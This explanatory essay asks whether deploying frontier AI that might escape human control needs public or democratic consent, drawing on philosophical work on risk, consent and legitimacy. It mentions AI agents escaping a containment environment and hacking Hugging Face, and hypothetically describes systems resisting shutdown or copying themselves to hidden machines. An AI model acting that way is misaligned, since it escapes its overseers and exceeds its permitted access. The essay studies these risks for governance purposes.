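# Democratic consent and public debate before deploying AI that could escape human control

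## What is at issue when risky AI is deployed without public debate

The debate over democratic consent to AI is about who may decide to build and use systems that their own makers consider dangerous. A small number of companies, including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta, develop frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI models. The heads of some of these companies say that people could lose control of what they are building. They also decide when to build and deploy it, mostly without any legislature or electorate deciding first.

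Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026, "We could lose control of the future to AI". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported both remarks. Altman added that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Both companies had released new models within the previous week.

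Governments drew opposite conclusions. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, took the executives to be admitting that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about control are no reason to pause development or build new global governance. His position suggests the simplest argument against requiring special consent, which is that an elected government has heard the warnings and chosen to let the companies proceed, so the public has already decided through its representatives. But a government that does not intervene has not thereby asked anyone whether to run the risk, least of all the people in other countries who would share it.

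### What losing control would mean

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, temporarily or for good. In a mild case, a program keeps running after its operator orders it to stop, and the operator has to cut its network access instead. A more serious case would be a system that had copied itself onto machines its operators could not find, or one that ran so much of a country's payments or power supply that nobody dared to switch it off. In the most extreme case, people permanently lose the power to decide how their societies run. The incidents of 2026, such as when OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, were closer to the mild case because people could still intervene.

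Humans could gradually and permanently lose control even if nobody plots it and no AI disobeys an order. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation to thrive. In their account, as AI does more of the work and does it better, decision-makers everywhere come under pressure to replace people, and those who refuse lose ground to those who don't. Companies that profit from the change can then spend their gains on shaping policy and opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse it. This makes consent difficult to obtain because the public never gets a single proposal to accept or refuse.

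Good behaviour by the AI might not be enough either. Researchers call a system aligned when it pursues the aims its makers intended. In OpenAI's statement of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that even if alignment succeeded perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

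It is very unclear how likely any of this is. In *The Problem* (2024), the research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Louise Liebeskind, in The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King*, cites a 2022 survey in which experts' median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for founding work on deep learning, publicly disagreed with the warnings the other two signed in 2023.

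Estimates of the risk vary partly because nobody has yet run a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Every estimate extrapolates from weaker systems, and methods that restrain those may not work on a system whose reasoning its overseers cannot follow. Motives can also bias the estimates. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, pointed to the industry's commercial interests and to how hard researchers find it to accept that their life's work might do severe harm. Both would tend to push estimates down. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, suspects a bias in the other direction, because the story of an inevitable, godlike AI that only its makers can keep safe is convenient for them.

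The question of permission can be addressed before this dispute is settled. Imposing a risk means exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. If a company's leaders believe the danger is real and deploy the AI anyway, then by their own judgment they are imposing a risk.

### Four decisions under one word

Deployment means putting an AI system to real use, through public release, use inside the company that built it, or adoption in government. In public debate, people often use the word to include training, which confuses four separate decisions made at different times and sometimes by different people.

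A developer first decides whether to train a model, and training can be hazardous before anyone uses the result. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In November, Amodei delayed the initial training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Both companies chose to delay. Altman thinks developers should defer training unless they can make an "extremely strong" case that people will stay in control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026), but someone still has to judge whether a developer has met that standard.

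Internal use is a developer's use of a model for its own work, before or without public release. The company decides on this use too, and outsiders see less of it than of anything else. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026 and that each version speeds up work on the next. The fear is that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, again under a rule it wrote for itself.

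By deployment, most people mean release, which gives customers or the public access to a model. The company makes this decision too, although regulators in some places can restrict a model. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) describes a report, based on more than two dozen sources, that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to ask whether some internal models could safely be released at all. Withholding such a model would not by itself stop the company from using it internally.

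In government, officials such as ministers, agency heads and military commands decide whether to buy or commission an AI system. Elected politicians have some authority over these officials, but the people subject to the system may still have no say. McGovern Foundation's *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* gives the examples of patients, students and job applicants bound by a verdict from a system "they did not choose and cannot appeal". Stimson Center's *Don’t Tread on Me* argues that AI without federal safeguards makes power illegible to the public, which would weaken the oversight that is supposed to be an advantage of government adoption.

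The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that any legitimate process would first settle whether to build the technology. Steven Boykey Sidley, a professor in Johannesburg, called for a vote in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* but conceded, "I have no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper". Asking separately about each decision, such as whether to train or release a model, would make the ballot easier to write, though still difficult. "Do you want AI?" is too vague, but people could at least answer "May companies train models beyond a stated level of capability?" A vote on release would also come too late for a danger that arises in training or internal use.

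### Consent, legitimacy and acceptance

Suppose the owner of a ground-floor flat installs a wood stove that slightly raises the risk of fire for the whole building. The neighbours find out and grumble but do nothing, and one or two come to like the warm stairwell. This is acceptance, which means approving of something or putting up with it. The neighbours would have given informed consent if the owner had explained the risk beforehand and every neighbour had understood it, been free to refuse, and agreed.

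Now suppose the building's rules leave such matters to a residents' meeting, which votes eleven to one for the stove. The outvoted neighbour has not personally agreed, but the decision binds her because the meeting had the right to make it. That right to decide for others is legitimacy. The vote is a small example of collective consent, which is permission given on behalf of a whole population by a procedure that binds those who disagree. The meeting's decision can be legitimate even if it is a bad one, and an owner who never asked does not gain the right to decide for everyone just because the stove turns out to be safe.

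Acceptance of AI can look like consent when it is closer to resignation. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who expected humanity to end up permanently disempowered under a (hopefully benevolent) AI. He told her that he did not prefer this outcome, but that superintelligence was something "which we cannot stop at this point". Someone who believes this has not consented in any ordinary sense, because consent requires that refusing would have made a difference.

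Public consent is commonly said to require three things. The first is information about what a system can do, what its makers fear and what nobody yet knows. The second is deliberation, which is reasoned discussion among people who have balanced information and time to weigh it. The third is contestability, which means that those affected by a decision can challenge it by going to someone with the power to change it.

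Liebeskind doubts that any public could deliberate well about a new technology, because she thinks democratic deliberation is slow and reactive and people cannot deliberate well about a problem they have not yet seen. She imagines Thomas Newcomen, whose steam engine has just drained a flooded coal mine in 1712, calling a summit of monarchs and serfs to decide how the world should use it. None of them could have foreseen much of the industrial revolution. The objection is serious, but the parallel is imperfect because the makers of frontier AI have warned that it might end human self-rule, while Newcomen gave no such warning about his engine.

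### From an elected board to a dispute over sovereignty

One of the earliest proposals to let the public decide came from Sam Altman of OpenAI. He told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board". He explained that if he were not part of the project, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" OpenAI created no such board, as Émile Torres complains in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a polemic published by Truthdig. Marcus's *Sam Altman, then and now* puts the remark next to OpenAI's May 2024 announcement of a safety committee that included Altman himself.

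By 2023, delegates of states had replaced the elected representatives proposed in 2016. When Rebecca Jarvis of ABC asked who should put guardrails on ChatGPT, Altman replied "Society should", and described a meeting of major governments and trusted international institutions that would write a governing document for developers.

Two public letters in 2023 brought the matter to a wide audience. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, citing a society-wide loss of control among other dangers. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, which also opposed letting unelected technology leaders decide whether to take such risks, but no pause followed. In May Altman, Hinton, Bengio and others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics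 and nuclear war. It did not address who should decide how to respond. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence partly addressed this by making strong public buy-in a condition for building superintelligence.

The dispute of late 2026 began with an October lecture at Harvard by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will displace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this view because they think the displacement is inevitable, not because they think it is good. On 18 November, Ball published an adapted text, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's.

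A week later Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They draw an analogy with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the machine kills fewer people, they argue, insisting on a human driver looks irrational and perhaps unethical, and the same would hold for medicine or disaster prevention once AI demonstrably did better there. Amodei had said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but also that people should stay in charge of many things even where they make worse decisions. Rivals objected publicly. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society, and Altman insisted that people keep agency over the future.

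Amodei replied the same day that the view attributed to him was absurd and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". According to Castro, Amodei accused the report of conflating AI that governs society with AI that completes a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. The distinction is sound for any single task, but Kulveit and colleagues are worried about the combined effect of many tasks. A society could hand over power without ever deciding to, by handing over one sensible task after another.

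Lovely also raised a problem of timing. Amodei has suggested that a group of elected governments jointly oversee AI, partly because he fears that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. He called this "the work of years", but also wrote that what he calls powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. On that timetable, companies would build powerful AI before the public had a say.

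On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. The next day, Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, described the stakes as a possible transfer of key decisions across global society from humans to machines. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each increase. Constantin noted that they did not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The two leaders also wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should go, but they called for an agreement among AI labs.

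## Can individuals consent to a risk that everyone bears?

An agreement among AI labs, even one that every lab kept, would leave out almost everyone who bears the risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses the example of a taxi ride to argue that it is wrong to endanger people without asking them.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, imagines a passenger sitting in the back of a car with two close relatives when the drawbridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passenger says no, as almost anyone would. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman in August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5. Nobody could calculate the probability of disaster, the stakes were far larger, and Altman, unlike the driver,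 had not asked the people at risk. Häggström thinks each difference gave Altman more reason for restraint. The point about stakes is the least convincing, because a product that helps millions of people is a much better reason to take a risk than saving five minutes.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 did not cause a global catastrophe, but that good outcome does not justify taking the risk. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) imagines an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a heavy transport crosses it, although the bridge has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing. Even if the bridge holds, most people would say she acted wrongly.

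The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson states the principle behind both cases: people have a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm by others, and anyone who wants to override that right needs a good reason. In medicine, that reason is usually the patient's informed consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, this doctrine replaced an older ethos of "doctor knows best" during the twentieth century. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, made voluntary consent "absolutely essential" in medical research. Asveld (2006) explains in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* that some people have proposed using informed consent to make technological risks legitimate too.

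### The veto problem

A developer cannot limit a global risk to people who accept it, as a surgeon can operate only on patients who agree. If everyone may refuse, a single refusal stops the project, and even if only one person in a million objected, 8,000 people worldwide would refuse. If nobody may refuse, the decision might still be fair, but it isn't informed consent, because such a procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", as Hansson writes in a passage quoted by Häggström.

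This difficulty is much older than AI. Hansson points out that if everyone had to consent, one resident could stop all her neighbours from driving, because each car slightly raises her chance of dying, and they could stop her from heating her house with coal. Everyone would block everyone else, in what he calls "a society of stalemates". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was then working on safety at OpenAI, made a similar point in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. He argued that people who ask who gave OpenAI the right to release language models could as well ask who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power and cars.

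A veto is also not neutral, because it favours people who prefer the status quo. A patient dying of cancer who hopes that AI will find a cure could claim a veto over delay, just as her neighbour claims one over deployment, and they cannot both have it. The neighbour can answer that a developer is imposing the risk on her, while nobody imposed the cancer on the patient. Most people think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to rescue her, but this only makes the neighbour's claim stronger than the patient's, not absolute.

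Critics also object that medical consent comes too late. A patient accepts or refuses a treatment that someone else has chosen. If AI developers copied this, the public could accept or reject a finished system but would have no say in whether to build something safer instead.

### Tacit and hypothetical consent

One possible solution is to look for consent that people have given without saying so. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong applies this idea to deliberate changes to the climate, such as spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere to counter global warming. Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the closest analogy to deploying superhuman AI, because it too could affect virtually everyone.

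Tacit consent, which Wong calls implied consent, is agreement inferred from what people do in similar situations. If people accept a certain risk of death in order to drive, perhaps they have implicitly accepted an equal risk from another technology. Wong objects that this requires an objective scale for comparing such different risks, and that people may have different values in different areas of life. Whoever understood the scale could also end up deciding for everyone else. The inference is even weaker for AI, because a person who uses a chatbot to write emails has expressed no view about the next model, and someone who has never used one bears the same risk.

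In 1748 David Hume mocked the similar inference that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship in his sleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. People who object to a global risk have even less choice, because they would bear it wherever they went.

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if asked under fair conditions. It is the easiest kind of consent to obtain, because nobody has to ask for it. But it is unclear why an agreement that never happened should bind anyone. Wong adds that if the fairness of the imagined conditions is what justifies the decision, the consent plays no part in justifying it.

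Hansson argues that the imagined people would not all use the same rule for choosing under risk. Someone who wants above all to avoid the worst outcome would probably reject any avoidable chance of human extinction, while someone who wants the best result on average might accept a large chance if the benefits were great enough. They may also disagree about what counts as a benefit, since some people would welcome a life of comfort under a benevolent superintelligence and others would consider it a defeat.

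Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when a patient arrives unconscious and will die without treatment, because they cannot ask. A developer can ask the public, so it has less excuse for guessing what the public would say.

### Compensation and collective consent

A developer might compensate people for the risk instead of getting their consent. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick considered whether people may cross the boundaries set by others' rights if they compensate them. He also asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation. Hansson thinks that theories of rights have no good answer, because they treat even the theft of a penny as a violation and so give no natural threshold below which a risk stops counting.

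Compensation works tolerably well for car accidents, where an insurer can pay the victim or the family. Human extinction would leave nobody to pay, so people would have to be paid in advance. American regulators value a statistical life at roughly ten million dollars. At that price, a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth ten dollars per person, or 80 billion dollars for the world, which the largest technology companies could afford. A 2 per cent risk would cost 200,000 dollars per person and 1,600 trillion dollars in total, more than ten times the world's annual output. Even if someone could pay this, people who were paid but could not refuse the risk would not have consented to it.

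Others have tried to adapt consent to groups. Wong lists Varelius among the philosophers who have written about collective consent, but considers its justification controversial. One version gives each person power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. This makes sense for an airport, where a family living beside the runway has more to lose than an occasional passenger. With a risk of extinction, however, everyone's life is at stake. Giving each person a veto on that basis would bring back the stalemate, while giving each person an equal share of the decision would be close to holding an ordinary vote.

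Häggström accepts that the medical model of consent does not suit engineering projects that affect whole societies, but he denies that companies may therefore proceed without "democratically legitimate collective consent". He wants elections in which campaigns centre on AI risk and voters are well informed about it. This fits the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, but it gives up the individual's right to refuse.

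### A fair system of risk-taking

Hansson bases his own solution on what each person gains from being exposed to risk. He starts from the standard rule in risk analysis, which allows a risk if the total benefits exceed the total expected harm. Under that rule, a factory may poison its neighbours if its customers elsewhere gain more than the neighbours lose. He then considers requiring that each exposed person gain more from the activity than she risks. This would protect the neighbours, but it would also stop nearly all traffic, because pedestrians gain nothing from a stranger's drive.

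Hansson looks at the whole system of risks instead of single activities. A pedestrian endangered by cars may also drive, and she gains more from a town with cars than she loses. People who live beside one factory may never buy its products but may use those of a distant factory, whose neighbours buy from theirs, so both groups are better off. But such a system could leave all the dangerous work to a lower class that benefits only slightly. Hansson therefore adds a requirement of justice, that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

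Frontier AI could meet this test in principle. If AI cured malaria and the cure reached everyone, a farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot might gain more than she risked. But nobody has guaranteed her a share of the benefits, and a catastrophe would kill her as surely as it would kill a shareholder in San Francisco. Drivers endanger one another, but the farmer cannot expose OpenAI or Anthropic to a comparable risk. Exchanges of risk also balance out over time only if most people survive each one.

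Someone also has to judge whether the system works to her advantage. That depends on how likely disaster is, and experts disagree enormously about the odds. Hansson notes that for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. In his example, a man checks a revolver and says he knows it is empty. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse, because he now needs more certainty than he did when nothing was at stake.

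### No way back, and people who cannot answer

A volunteer in a drug trial can usually leave if she changes her mind, and the next parliament can repeal an ordinary bad law. Nobody could withdraw consent after extinction. After a permanent loss of control, people might still be alive and want to withdraw their consent, but they would have no way to do so.

Even consent from everybody might not be enough. Wong mentions the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's point that consent cannot normally justify some things, such as slavery. A population that voted to give up self-government forever would be in a similar position to a person who agreed to be enslaved, and it would be giving up its children's self-government too.

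Roughly three in ten people are under 18, so even a unanimous vote of the world's adults would leave out more than two billion people. Parents can consent to medical treatment for a child if it serves the child's interests, and they can usually refuse it. With a global risk, a parent's refusal protects the child only if it stops the whole project.

*Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (Gunderson, 2008) argues that appeals to the consent of future generations are confused, so the principle of informed consent gives no reason to restrict genetic changes that descendants would inherit. The same reasoning applies to AI, because people who do not exist yet cannot consent to either deploying it or delaying it. The case for protecting them from a lasting risk therefore has to rest on what they could lose, rather than on their lack of consent.

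### From one in a million to one in two

Suppose that releasing a model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths would be 8,000, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Yet each person's risk of death would be only one in a million. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed thresholds for disregarding a lethal risk are one in 100,000 and one in a million. A risk that each individual could reasonably ignore can therefore be serious for the population as a whole.

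Häggström gives the figure serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10<sup>16</sup> people could live on Earth in the future. Counting them raises the expected deaths from 8,000 to 10 billion. With Bostrom's larger estimates, which include people living in other galaxies, even crossing a street would look unacceptable, because it has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe.

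This puzzle matters less for frontier AI because estimates of the risk are often not tiny. Häggström cites a 2023 interview in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent. Häggström thinks it is well into double digits.

Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of existential catastrophe, such as extinction, that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He admitted that his own might be as high as 2 per cent, mainly because he was curious about questions such as what came before the Big Bang and why there is anything at all.

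Häggström describes Aaronson's reason differently, as the hope that AI will save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson did make that argument in a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*. He wrote that even before AI he had put the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2 per cent. He also explained that his Faust parameter was not an estimate of the danger from AI. He separately estimated a chance of about 2 per cent that the AI race would play a central role in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central role in saving humanity.

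Häggström warns that accepting a 2 per cent risk once is very different from accepting it at every release. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. The total risk reaches 18 per cent after ten releases and passes 50 per cent at the 35th. To keep the total at 2 per cent over 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of no more than about one in 1,700.

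The risks from different releases are probably not independent. The models may all have the same dangerous hidden flaw or all lack it, in which case the total risk would grow more slowly than if they were. But later models are more capable, so the risk from each release could rise. In either case, limiting the risk of each release is not enough if nobody limits the total across all companies. Aaronson's definition avoids this mistake because he was naming the total risk he would accept in exchange for all the answers.

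A Faust parameter also describes only one person. Aaronson's willingness to accept a 2 per cent risk is no reason for someone with a limit of one in a million to accept it. His views have since changed. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (September 2026), he wrote that he had been wrong about civilisation's greatest challenge and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, had been right.

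### What delay costs

Waiting to develop superintelligence is also risky. About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He knows the dangers well, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make them widely known.

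Suppose superintelligence would prevent all deaths as soon as it arrived, unless it killed everyone. During a year's delay, 60 million people would die, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population, so the delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If a year of safety research cut the risk from 10 to 9 per cent, it would save 80 million expected lives and justify the wait, but a cut to only 9.5 per cent would save 40 million, fewer than would die during the delay.

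Bostrom's more elaborate models count only the interests of people who already exist, assume that a good outcome would make lives longer and better, and include the rate at which safety research reduces the danger. Clark (2026) quotes the main results in *Import AI 445*. If the initial risk is low, it is best to launch as soon as possible, unless safety research is progressing exceptionally fast, when a delay of a couple of months may be worthwhile. If the risk is higher, the best delay is longer, but typically still under ten years. Waiting longer is justified only if the initial risk is very high and progress on safety is slow.

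Such high risks can look acceptable because the potential gain is so large. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400. Launching it would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of survival was above 40 in 1,400, or about 3 per cent. It does not follow from this gain in life expectancy that a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is acceptable, and Bostrom does not say that it is. In his more realistic models, he assumes, among other things, that extra years become less valuable as people get more of them.

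Bostrom would move quickly towards the capability and then be prepared to slow down in the last stages before full deployment, when a brief pause could do the most good. He worries that an early pause would discredit the idea of pausing, and that a pause that exempted national security would leave the military with powerful AI while the public got little benefit. Jack Clark of Anthropic notes that critics might compare this plan to catching a falling knife, because the timing has to be just right.

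The largest omission is future generations. In an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that he has left out important factors and says he originally planned a second analysis, from the standpoint of minimising existential risk. That analysis could give a very different answer, because a few years' delay is a small loss compared with the loss of all future people. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expected people to cite it in support of acceleration anyway. Häggström, in a reply to Bostrom, calls accelerating AI under present circumstances "abhorrent".

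In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studies a similar trade-off, but with income as the main benefit. The decision-maker is a "social planner", an imaginary ruler who wants the best for everyone. One version uses logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing (Markus' Academy, 2023, summarising Jones's lecture). If AI brings 10 per cent growth a year and a 1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe, the planner would accept a one-in-three chance of the end of humanity in return for incomes about 50 times higher, according to The Digital Speaker's *AI*.

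The result implies that a year of life is initially worth about six times a year's consumption. A 1 per cent risk of losing it lowers wellbeing by 0.06 units, while 10 per cent growth adds 0.10, so the planner keeps AI running. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable to them. After 40 years, a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, so the yearly risk lowers wellbeing by 0.10, which equals the gain from growth, and the planner stops. By then incomes have risen by a factor of *e*<sup>4</sup>, or about 55, and the chance that humanity has survived is *e*<sup>−0.4</sup>, or 67 per cent.

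But the answer depends heavily on how much people value extra income. If that value falls faster as people get richer, which is another standard assumption in economics, the planner in the same calculation stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent.

### Can a good gamble replace consent?

Even if Bostrom's calculation is right and going ahead would give the average person a longer life, his comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's permission. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the surgeon is certain that the operation is the patient's best chance of survival.

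A risk can also be unfair to individuals even when the totals are favourable. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who has a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of ten. Hansson nonetheless thinks that a rational manager could refuse to send him, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights. The same risk would be much easier to justify if the repairman volunteered.

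People's interests in AI differ widely, and an average conceals this. A woman of 85 might gain a great deal from an early launch and lose little if it went wrong. Her great-grandson would probably lose little by waiting ten years for a safer system. Some people do not want to live for centuries at all. Jones's planner and Bostrom's averages settle these conflicts by adding everyone's gains and losses together, but people also disagree about whether to do that.

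Sometimes a good gamble is clearly enough to justify taking a risk without a vote. If an asteroid were going to hit the Earth next month and the only rocket that could deflect it had a 10 per cent chance of failing, hardly anyone would insist on a referendum, because there would be no time and almost everyone would agree about the danger and the remedy. Neither is true of superintelligence. People disagree about how dangerous it is and whether they want it at all, and much of the time pressure comes from companies racing to build it.

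The surgery comparison also fails in a way that favours Bostrom. A patient who refuses an operation risks only her own life, but people who block superintelligence would also refuse it for others who want it and may die without it. Whichever choice society makes will impose a risk on people who did not agree to it. A calculation of life expectancy can help people choose between those risks, but it does not give Altman or his opponents the right to choose for everyone else.

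## When does democracy require a public decision?

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, distinguish whether somebody uses power well from why that person should have it at all. In their example, a man is much better with money than his friend, who spends impulsively and keeps buying risky shares. He would manage the friend's savings better than the friend does, but that does not entitle him to take them over. Similarly, a developer could be careful, fair and right about the odds of its AI escaping human control, and still be unable to justify having the power to decide whether to deploy it.

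Individual consent is one way to authorise deployment, but it gives everyone a veto. Stone and Mittelstadt, who write about automated decisions such as screening job applicants, conclude that consent works only where the stakes are low and people can reasonably refuse. For higher stakes they turn to democratic authorisation, in which people have equal influence over a decision that binds them all. But nobody expects a democracy to vote on every decision, such as whether a company may release a new phone. Philosophers disagree about which decisions belong to the public, and their theories give different answers for frontier AI.

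### Who is entitled to a say?

In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) describes the intuition behind the all-affected principle as wanting a say in decisions that significantly affect one's life. It is hard to decide who counts as affected. Suppose that only people whom a decision actually affects may vote on whether a company should train a dangerous model. A decision not to train it would not affect outsiders, so they would have had no right to vote, but a decision to train it would mean that everyone on Earth had that right. It would therefore be impossible to determine who could vote until the vote was over.

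The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out this circularity in 2007. His solution, restated in *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011), is to include everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. Almost any government could do something that affects almost anyone, so his solution leads to a single worldwide electorate that votes on everything. He accepts that this may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people care so little about distant strangers.

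*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but argues that it defeats the principle's original purpose of determining who should vote on what. If everyone should vote on everything, the principle gives no more reason for a world vote on superintelligence than for a world vote on one city's bus fares.

Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, argues that people should be able to influence an organisation if and only if its decisions regularly or deeply affect their important interests. He applies this to private companies as well as states, and counts indirect influence, such as acting through representatives. By this standard, a woman in Lagos should have a say over an AI model that could kill her, even if she has never used it, but not over bus fares in Leeds.

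On the rival view, only people who are subject to a rule need a vote on it. A state needs authority from the people it commands because it can fine, imprison and conscript them, while a company that releases a model commands nobody. This view keeps democracy manageable, and it explains why a shopkeeper gets no vote on whether a better shop may open across the road. Robert Nozick made a similar point with the example of a woman who receives four marriage proposals. Her choice deeply affects all four men, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it.

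Fung replies that a nonbinding decision, such as one by an employer, can restrict freedom as much as a law does. He also excludes personal decisions such as marriage by limiting his principle to organisations. A more direct answer to Nozick is that each suitor wants something that is the woman's to give, so her refusal takes nothing that belonged to him. A developer deploying AI that could escape human control would be risking other people's survival, which does not belong to the developer.

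Loss of control is also a problem for the rival view, which holds that people are entitled to a vote because they are subject to rules. If people permanently lost the power to decide how their societies run, they would be subject to rules they had no part in making. Supporters of this view therefore have a reason to hold the vote beforehand, while it can still prevent that outcome.

*Defining the demos* asks what a group may do rather than who should belong to it. It argues that any group may run its own affairs but may not impose harms on outsiders, just as a person may do as she likes at home but not burn down the house next door. On this view, outsiders need a vote only if the group cannot avoid injuring them. A factory, for example, can prevent most pollution by fitting a filter. But a developer that cannot reduce a global risk to a negligible level must either refrain from imposing it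 or give outsiders a say.

### Unchecked power and public reasons

Republican philosophers (the name has nothing to do with the American party) consider a slave unfree even if his master never whips him and lets him go where he likes, because the master could still interfere in his life at will. Philip Pettit, whose book *Republicanism* (1997) revived this tradition, calls this condition domination. A reliable check on the master's power would end it.

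OpenAI and Anthropic's slowdowns in autumn 2026 did not meet this standard. The delays may have made everyone safer, but the companies chose when to begin and end them. A republican would also object to a wholly benevolent superintelligence that nobody could overrule.

Companies are constrained by laws, the threat of lawsuits, and the need to keep customers. These checks work well for a carmaker that sells faulty brakes, because an injured driver can sue and other drivers can buy a different car. They would not work for a permanent loss of control over AI, because a lawsuit would come too late and people who had never bought the product would suffer too.

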